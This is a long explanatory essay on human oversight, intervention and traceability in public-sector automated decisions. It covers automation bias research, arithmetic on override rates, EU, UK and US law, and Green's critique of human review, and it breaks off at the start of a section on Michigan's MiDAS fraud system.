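# Human oversight of AI in public-sector decisions: what intervention and traceability achieve

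## What human oversight, intervention and traceability mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, assess its outputs and intervene when needed. Governments rely on it when they use AI in decisions about individuals. Welfare agencies use software to flag claims that may be fraudulent, police forces to match faces against photographs, and armed forces to propose targets. Officials usually add that a person makes the final decision, but that person could be a caseworker who reopens the file and decides afresh or a clerk who clicks "approve" on a long queue of cases.

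*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. It defines human oversight as at least one human operator monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when the operator's involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. Lawyers use the related phrase "meaningful human involvement" for the standard that separates a real human decision from a formal sign-off on an automated one.

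An override is a decision by an authorised person that departs from the system's output. In 2026 the EDPS followed its paper with a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist adds suspending or disregarding an output as ways to intervene. It also covers traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct which data, system version, output and human reasons led to a decision. Institutions mark whether they keep audit trails and decision logs and can trace every decision to its grounds.

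To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it, according to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026). Their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn of an illusion of human control when an institution makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

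### One benefit claim, four chances to intervene

In a hypothetical case, a woman with two part-time cleaning jobs claims housing benefit. The agency's software compares the income she declared with payroll records, finds a mismatch and flags a probable overpayment. In fact one employer reported the same month's wages twice, and she owes nothing.

The agency could have dealt with this before using the system by testing the matching rule on old claims with irregular pay. It could also have designed the software to pass unclear cases to a person. The EDPS gives a nearly identical example, in which an eligibility system finds income records that conflict with declared income, and warns that such handovers happen only if someone builds them in. The EDPS advises institutions not to put a system into production if it needs frequent human correction to work properly.

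The next chance to intervene comes before the decision takes effect, when a caseworker might see the flag, ring the employer and dismiss the flag. The EDPS regards this stage as potentially the most consequential, because the harm has not happened yet. It is also where formal powers most easily go unused. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme of 2016 to 2019, staff could in theory override the debt notices, but management's targets rewarded volume, and the EDPS says many employees processed notices without proper review.

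If the caseworker misses the mistake, the woman can appeal, though by then she may already have lost money. Appeals help only the people who file them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions against judging an appeal process by the number of cases it receives, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right.

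Finally, someone can halt the system. The EDPS checklist includes a "stop-the-line" authority, under which operators can pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. Someone reviewing thousands of claims might also notice that the software keeps flagging people with two employers, a pattern a caseworker can't see from one odd payroll record. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study aggregate behaviour and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

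### Three records, and whether they are necessary

Traceability in the cleaner's case would take three different records:

- **Data sources:** which payroll entry the agency used, what period it covered, when it arrived and how the software joined it to her name.
- **System logs:** which version of the software ran, what it read, what score or flag it produced and what appeared on the caseworker's screen.
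- **The reviewer's reasons:** what the caseworker looked at, and why she accepted the flag or departed from it.

An agency can have any one of these without the others. The payroll entry would expose the double report, but the log might show only that the matching rule ran as its designers intended. A log entry reading "approved, 14:02" proves that somebody clicked, but that person may not have checked the decision.

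A person who cannot change, delay or stop the outcome is only an observer. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

A record may not be equally necessary. A caseworker with the payslips in front of her can correct the claim without writing anything down, and even a perfect record does not help the claimant if it stays in an archive. Records seem to matter mostly when someone else uses them later and has the power to act. An appeal body needs to know the grounds for the decision it is reviewing, anyone who might halt the system needs to see patterns across cases, and nobody can tell whether reviewers catch mistakes without some record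 of what they accepted.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets two stricter conditions for human control: "tracking", meaning that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons, and "tracing", meaning that an identifiable person bears effective responsibility. Its example is a ration shop using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person answered for the denial of rations. Tracing requires more than a log, because even a complete log can fail to identify a responsible person.

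### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with full powers may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It leads people to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Expertise does not reliably protect against it. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. Explanations can make matters worse. In another study the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations reduced their accuracy.

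People may also miss more errors when disagreeing with the AI takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they let more wrong suggestions through. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors. The participants were online crowdworkers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to officials. Still, the finding suggests that record-keeping rules can weaken oversight. If an agency requires written reasons for overrides but not for agreement, agreeing takes less work. Asking for a short reason in both cases would at least remove that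 difference.

### Why an output can be hard to check

Beck and colleagues could mark their participants' answers because the table contained the right figure. Public bodies often have no ground truth, meaning a known correct answer, to check an output against.

Reviewers sometimes have to decide months or years before the outcome is known, as with scores that estimate the risk of violence or long-term unemployment. Agencies then use proxies, such as re-arrest in place of reoffending. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, list delayed and proxy outcomes among the things developers neglect when they concentrate on predictive accuracy.

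Sometimes officials see outcomes only for the people they acted on. Fraud investigators learn whether the claims they open are fraudulent, but learn little about the rest. Statisticians call this selective labels, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives examples from child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in cases they chose to investigate. In bail decisions, by contrast, courts see missed hearings and re-arrests only among defendants they released. A judge who overrides a low risk score and detains someone therefore removes the evidence that could have shown the override was a mistake.

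Secrecy is another obstacle. In intelligence work, the source behind an output may be classified, so the person the output concerns cannot correct it and an outside auditor cannot test it. Some questions, such as whether a family's hardship is exceptional, have no agreed right answer. For these, the EDPS recommends giving operators criteria for a good decision. This makes decisions more consistent, but reasonable people can still dispute the criteria.

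### What an override rate hides

The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect about oversight. Simple arithmetic shows that we can learn little from it alone.

Suppose a system flags 10,000 cases and 2,000 of the flags are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong flags. They also spoil a share *f* of the 8,000 right ones by overriding them. The number of errors left after review is

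2,000(1 − *d*) + 8,000*f*.

Without review there would be 2,000 errors. Review reduces that number only if it adds fewer errors (8,000*f*) than it removes (2,000*d*), which means *d* must be more than 4*f*. If reviewers wrongly overturn 10% of the correct flags, they must catch more than 40% of the wrong ones to reduce the total.

The number of overrides is 2,000*d* + 8,000*f*, and very different reviewers can produce the same total:

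| Wrong flags corrected (*d*) | Right flags spoiled (*f*) | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 10% | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 2,600 |

Review halves the errors in the first row but adds 600 in the last, where the reviewers do no better than someone who overrides every tenth case without reading it.

The factor of four is the ratio of right flags to wrong ones, and it rises as the system becomes more accurate. If only 5% of flags were wrong, *d* would have to exceed 19*f*. A more accurate system is therefore harder to improve by review, even if reviewers don't get bored looking for rare mistakes.

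The sum also counts all errors equally, which few people would accept. Someone who owes nothing may receive a debt demand if a reviewer upholds a wrong flag, whereas the agency fails to recover an overpayment if a reviewer overturns a correct one. If the agency counts the first error as four times as bad as the second, review helps whenever *d* exceeds *f*. That weighting is a policy choice that can't be derived from the override rate.

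### Estimating what reviewers catch and spoil

Beck and colleagues measured both kinds of failure, which they called undercorrection (1 − *d*) and overcorrection (*f*). An agency can try to measure both in several ways.

It can audit a sample of past cases, provided the sample includes agreements. In the middle row of the table, an audit of the 1,000 overrides would find 600 good ones and 400 bad ones but miss the 1,400 wrong flags that reviewers accepted. If the auditor also checked 900 of the 9,000 agreements, about 140 would be wrong, which scales up to 1,400. Then *d* is 600 out of 2,000 and *f* is 400 out of 8,000. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, with different types of outcome in the sample. But sampling happens after the event, and it doesn't help a claimant whose case falls outside the sample.

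A second method is to plant errors. Airport security staff already use Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and shows screeners whether they spotted them. For software review, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes tracking the catch rate on such planted faults and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing its output. An agency can use planted errors to estimate *d*, but to estimate *f* it would have to plant flags it knows to be right. The method is limited because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. A benefits office must also ensure that test cases never turn into real debt demands.

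The remaining option is an independent second decision. Either two officials assess the same case without seeing each other's verdict, or one official records a judgement before seeing the system's output. With the second arrangement, the agency can directly measure how often the output moved someone from a right answer to a wrong one, provided the right answer eventually becomes known. Otherwise, the agency learns only how often its officials disagree. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because two caseworkers reading the same faulty payroll entry may well make the same mistake.

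All three methods take staff time, and the numbers still need interpretation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading correction rates alongside case reviews, the reasons for rejections and the time spent, because a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of good oversight.

### Which outputs reach a reviewer

So far every flagged case has gone to a person. When there are too many outputs for that, an agency may send reviewers only those the system appears uncertain about. In *Beyond accuracy* (November 2026), Yorke tested how much such a rule depends on technical details that a manager might never see.

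Yorke used GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, to sort 1,200 questions put to the British Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. Yorke tested the model under eight set-ups, which differed in such things as whether the instructions included examples or told the model to reason first. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label but the human coders gave a different one, so agreement between set-ups does not show that a label is correct.

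Yorke then applied a single hypothetical rule that would send an output to a human if its confidence score was below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs. Under the default set-up it flagged 36.0%, and the outputs it left alone were 83.6% accurate, against 69.6% overall, so the rule did pick out weaker answers. Under the set-up with step-by-step reasoning it flagged 0.9%, or about 11 of the 1,200 outputs, so a flawless reviewer could have corrected at most 11 of the roughly 378 that differed from the human label.

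The experiment covers one task and one model, and Yorke observed no actual reviewers. The way the score was extracted may also partly explain the extreme result. When the model reasons before answering, the procedure can read the score at a point before the final answer, so the figure may not measure the model's confidence in that answer. Yorke cannot check this because someone deleted the cloud environment that stored the raw outputs, and usable labels and scores survive for only eight of the original 17 set-ups. Yorke reran the default set-up five months later under a model name that did not fix the version, and so cannot say how much of the variation came from the set-ups and how much from changes over time.

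## What the law requires in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States

An agency may or may not have to provide these checks, depending on how the law classifies its system. Some laws require oversight for risky uses of AI, even if a person makes the final decision. Others protect people only when no person takes a real part in the decision, so an agency may be able to avoid their requirements by adding a reviewer. The European Union has both types.

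### The AI Act's rules on logs, oversight and explanations

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, many of them in government, such as deciding who gets public benefits or has to repay them, evaluating evidence in criminal investigations, and examining asylum claims. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A benefits agency that buys its software is a deployer. If it builds its own, it is also a provider.

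Some government software falls outside these rules. The Act covers systems that infer from the data they receive how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the software in the cleaner's case only compared two income figures, the Act might not cover it. A system on the Annex III list can also be exempt from the high-risk label if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so it does not cover most risk scores about individuals.

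Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26. Six months may be too short for some public decisions. If a claimant receives a debt demand a year after the software flagged her, the agency could already have lawfully deleted the log.

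Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers system logs and does not require a record of why a caseworker accepted a flag. Its closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result, but they need not show how the result was verified.

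Article 14 is about design. A provider must develop a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
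- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

The Act qualifies the list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so the strength of each power depends on the system. It sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers should catch. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, warns that an override gives little assurance if staff do not understand it, managers discourage it or there is no time to use it. Crick is chief scientific adviser at the UK's culture department and wrote in a personal capacity.

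For remote biometric identification, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A wide exception allows EU or national law to remove this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to arrest or detention. Even where the requirement applies, it may offer less protection than it appears to, because both people could start from the same proposed match and be misled by the same resemblance. Article 26 separately bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded images.

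Article 26 also requires an agency that deploys a system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the supervising authority and suspend use. This duty to suspend use falls on the agency rather than on an individual caseworker. The agency must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them, with different rules for law enforcement. Article 27 requires public bodies, before first use, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it.

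Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers almost all Annex III systems, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a caseworker signed the decision. An explanation does not change the decision, so the cleaner could learn that a payroll mismatch had led to the flag and still need an ordinary appeal to cancel the debt.

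The Act does not apply to systems that governments or their contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). If an intelligence service's system is later used for ordinary police work, that use comes under the Act because the system no longer serves only those purposes.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the design requirements in Articles 12 and 14, and the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 19, 26 and 27. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards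 and national supervisory authorities were not ready.

The postponement of Chapter III does not directly cover the right to an explanation, which is in Article 86, in a different chapter. The right's practical value before December 2027 is doubtful, however, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

Older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system into service before the cut-off date, it can supply more units of the same type and model without new obligations, unless the design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 Act set a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030.

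The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They must now "take measures to support" that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26 still requires more for high-risk systems, whose overseers must be competent and trained, but this requirement does not apply until December 2027.

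An agency cannot tell whether a system flags one ethnic group more than others if it may not process data on ethnicity. A new Article 4a could improve oversight of such patterns across cases by allowing deployers to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union gave the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, which can wrongly restrict people's rights. However, the article does not require agencies to look for bias.

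Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. Someone who receives a mistaken debt demand might object to the delay for the opposite reason, because they must wait sixteen more months for the protection of duties that the EU had already adopted.

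### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In the meantime, people in the EU depend largely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A government agency is more likely to rely on an authorising law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

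Article 22 is easy to avoid because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a caseworker looks at the flag before sending the debt demand, the agency can argue that the article does not apply. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) points out that such rules may encourage agencies to add a superficial reviewer in order to avoid them. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance requiring oversight to be meaningful and not just a token gesture, but Green notes that they gave no standard for telling the two apart.

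In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that any decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's reading, an applicant could have been left without an explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and the agency that had the information had taken no decision.

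After SCHUFA, how heavily a person relied on the score matters more than whether that person signed the decision. The reasoning could extend to a public agency whose officials nearly always stop a payment when a score is high. But the court did not say how heavy the reliance must be, and a score that only leads someone to open a file may not have a significant enough effect. The same court had already gone further for airline passenger data in 2022, when it required a person to review each automated match.

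An agency that wants to show it does not draw strongly on a score will probably point to its override rate. According to Green, some official guidance also treats very frequent agreement with a score as a sign that the decision is really automated. The override rate therefore has a legal use even though it is a poor measure of the quality of review, since careless overrides would help the agency's argument as much as good ones.

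### The UK's new rules and the committee that criticised them

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rule on solely automated decisions. Article 22 made these decisions unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, published while the Act was still a draft, called the new approach a material relaxation because it permits such decisions if the people affected have certain safeguards.

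Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, people must be given information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets a minister specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement. Those regulations could set a demanding standard or approve a form of review that rarely catches mistakes.

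Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. Oddly, the new rules give the cleaner the four rights in Article 22C only if software alone sends her the debt demand. If a caseworker is meaningfully involved but makes the wrong decision, the cleaner must use whatever appeal benefits law provides.

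In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered what a human reviewer adds. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions. Crick quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make involvement meaningful. The committee thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. This standard is demanding, given the evidence on automation bias, and to meet it an agency might have to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the output.

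The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also found that technology companies are too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to identify risks. A local council that buys a risk score may have no way to inspect how the vendor built it. The government had two months to respond to these recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

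### The duty to inquire

An older rule of English public law may help people whom Article 22C does not cover. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on AI have a duty to find out whether that reliance is justified. The duty comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester.

Tameside's newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, although its predecessor had agreed to replace them with comprehensives. The council had to select pupils before the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the earlier plan. Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister lost because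 he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers' help.

Huq extends this to the tools that officials use. Where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The amount of inquiry needed would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. A caseworker who checked the cleaner's payslips would need to know little about the matching software. If the caseworker accepted the flag without checking, the agency would need some reason to trust it, such as test results for people with two employers.

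The argument avoids the main difficulty with Article 22C because it does not depend on showing that a human's involvement was a sham. It also gives agencies a reason to keep records. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the same duty to councils' use of AI and warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key inputs came from, why they were relevant or how good they were.

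The duty is hard to enforce, however. In 2014, in a case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that the authority itself mainly decides what inquiries to make. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. But the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2019 that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

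The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this lenient standard is adequate when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq disagrees, arguing that if an authority relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational, and the court can then intervene under the existing test. Huq's solution would change the law less, but Craig's worry seems justified in at least one common situation. An agency that had read the vendor's accuracy figures and asked nothing further might well pass a test of bare rationality, even if those figures were a poor guide to the system's accuracy for the agency's own claimants.

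Judicial review also depends on people bringing cases. Claimants must know that AI was involved, find a lawyer and act quickly, and if they win, they usually get a fresh decision rather than the one they wanted. Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has examined where judicial review is suited to scrutinising automated decisions and where it is not yet.

### The US budget office's memo and Homeland Security

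The United States has no general federal statute like the AI Act or the GDPR. Some states regulate particular uses, such as police reports drafted with AI. Federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. A later administration can replace the memo without going to Congress.

For "high-impact" AI, the memo requires agencies to test systems before use, monitor them, and assess their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. They must also train the people involved, let affected individuals appeal, and give the public a way to comment. These duties do not apply to national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

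A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), by an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of exploiting this definition. The Office of Management and Budget presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but DHS has declared that several of its tools in those categories are not, on the grounds that staff do not rely fully on the outputs when they act.

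One of the tools is a surveillance tower on the border, made by Anduril. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals in camera images, determines whether an object is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. In its public inventory of AI uses, DHS says the software is not high-impact because it only alerts agents to the presence of things it has been trained to recognise. Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where the government sends armed officers.

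The department's position has some merit, because a simple motion sensor also sends officers somewhere, and agents can look at who is there before they detain anyone. If every alert that led to a check counted as a principal basis, the label would cover much ordinary software. Froude argues more broadly that people cannot disregard an AI output once they have seen it, so it partly shapes whatever they do next. This may be true, but if that influence were enough to make an output a principal basis, "principal" would mean no more than "some".

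Froude's argument is stronger for the decision to send agents. An agent's own observations may be the main basis for an arrest, but the alert is probably the main basis for going there, and by the time the agent can check the alert in person, the encounter has begun. The memo covers "actions" as well as decisions. It also refers to "a" principal basis, which suggests that there can be more than one and that a human's judgement does not automatically displace the system's output. DHS could still reply that a brief encounter with border agents has no significant effect on anyone's rights, but that is hard to maintain where the encounter can end in deportation.

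The department's argument is somewhat circular, whether or not the towers should be labeled high-impact. If DHS avoids the label by pointing to human review, it also avoids the memo's requirements for testing, training and monitoring, which could have shown whether the human review works.

The table compares what happens under each rule when an agency adds a human reviewer.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect of adding a reviewer |
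|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | The system is high-risk | The duties remain |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated | The right may fall away, unless the reviewer draws strongly on a score |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | There is no meaningful human involvement | The safeguards fall away if the involvement is meaningful |
| *Tameside* duty | A public authority takes a decision | The duty remains, and may require less inquiry into the system if the reviewer relies on it less |
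| M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a decision or action | The agency may argue that the duties fall away |

### Green's objection to human oversight

All these rules assume that a capable reviewer improves decisions. Green disputes this after surveying 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about controversial American risk assessments. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following up academic and news articles, so the proportions may not hold for policies in general.

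Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm, but they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Studies from several American jurisdictions found that judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also found that judges were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and in one study, showing people how a model worked made them less able to detect its errors.

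An algorithm can change how much weight people give to different considerations. In simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other factors, when they saw a risk assessment. A judge might therefore disagree with the score but still treat the case as mainly about risk because of the software, and an override rate could not reveal this influence.

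In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Green claims that reviewers change too many right outputs to wrong ones for the number of errors they correct. Some of the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The findings on judges show more detention and greater racial disparity, which are serious harms, but they do not establish how many overrides were mistakes, because the outcomes for detained defendants are missing. Green also acknowledges a contrary finding from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Since reviewers can sometimes catch an algorithm's errors, an agency needs to find out whether its own reviewers can.

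The second objection is that oversight requirements make flawed systems acceptable to courts and the public. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. COMPAS predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court required a list of warnings about the tool and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change sentences, and if it may, judges' discretion does not resolve the court's concerns about errors and due process.

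Blame also shifts to the person who accepted the output, who is the easiest to discipline when something goes wrong, even though agency leaders and vendors choose the system, the data and the workload. The agency can praise the software while playing down the software's role in decisions. Austria's employment service, for instance, promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but told its critics that it was only a "second opinion". Homeland Security's argument about its towers has a similar effect, because it presents human review as a reason for less scrutiny of the system.

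### Institutional oversight and the case for individual review

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to justify this in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. Green does not want to leave decisions to software alone, and would allow human review where evidence supports it. But if an algorithm is too unreliable to use without a reviewer, Green would want it improved or abandoned.

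This puts the burden on the people who have the most power over the system. It would also have been appropriate for some of the failures described so far. The advisory group could not stop Ofqual's grading algorithm, but a public body with authority to refuse it could have. No caseworker could have fixed Robodebt by correcting one notice at a time while managers rewarded volume.

Approval in advance, however, concerns how a system performs across many cases, so it cannot rule out errors in individual ones. A system that is right 98% of the time could deserve approval and still be wrong about the cleaner, whose wages one employer had reported twice. Someone has to be able to check her payslips. Payroll formats, claimants and software also change after approval, and caseworkers who handle individual files may be the first to notice.

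Reviewers also do more than correct errors. Crick draws on work by legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who found that people in automated systems can justify decisions, take responsibility for them or slow them down. A caseworker who misses most wrong flags may still give a claimant reasons and a person to argue with. Green's evidence on accuracy does not show that this is worthless, but it suggests that an agency should not advertise such a reviewer as protection against mistakes or cut back its testing because it has one.

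Institutional checks can also become formalities. M-25-21 already contains some of what Green proposes, including impact assessments and public comment, but agencies classify their own systems and can waive the requirements. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to describe their oversight measures before using a high-risk system, but not to prove that the measures work or to win public approval. Even in a real public vote, a majority could approve a tool whose errors fall mainly on immigrants or benefit claimants, who would then need individual rights against that decision.

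Combining the two seems better than choosing between them. An agency could run a trial before adoption, measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce, and publish the results as part of its request for approval. It would keep individual review and appeals afterwards, and lose its approval if the reviewers' performance fell. The proposal is much harder to apply where nobody can establish the right answer. An agency cannot show that reviewers improve predictions of violence if it never learns whether the people it detained would have been violent. Green's test, applied strictly, would then prohibit the system. If the public body accepted a proxy such as re-arrest, it could approve a system that predicts re-arrest well but violence badly.

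## Benefit fraud findings with and without a human check in Michigan

An agency can learn how good its reviewers are only from decisions that someone has checked again. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency has rechecked tens of thousands of decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, it let a computer system make some findings of benefit fraud on its own, while staff took some part in others. The agency later reopened both groups under pressure from federal officials and a lawsuit, and published the share of findings it reversed in each.

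### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

The software firm FAST Enterprises built the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and the agency supplied the decision rules, which it called logic trees. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a case brought by five claimants, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked and remarked that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

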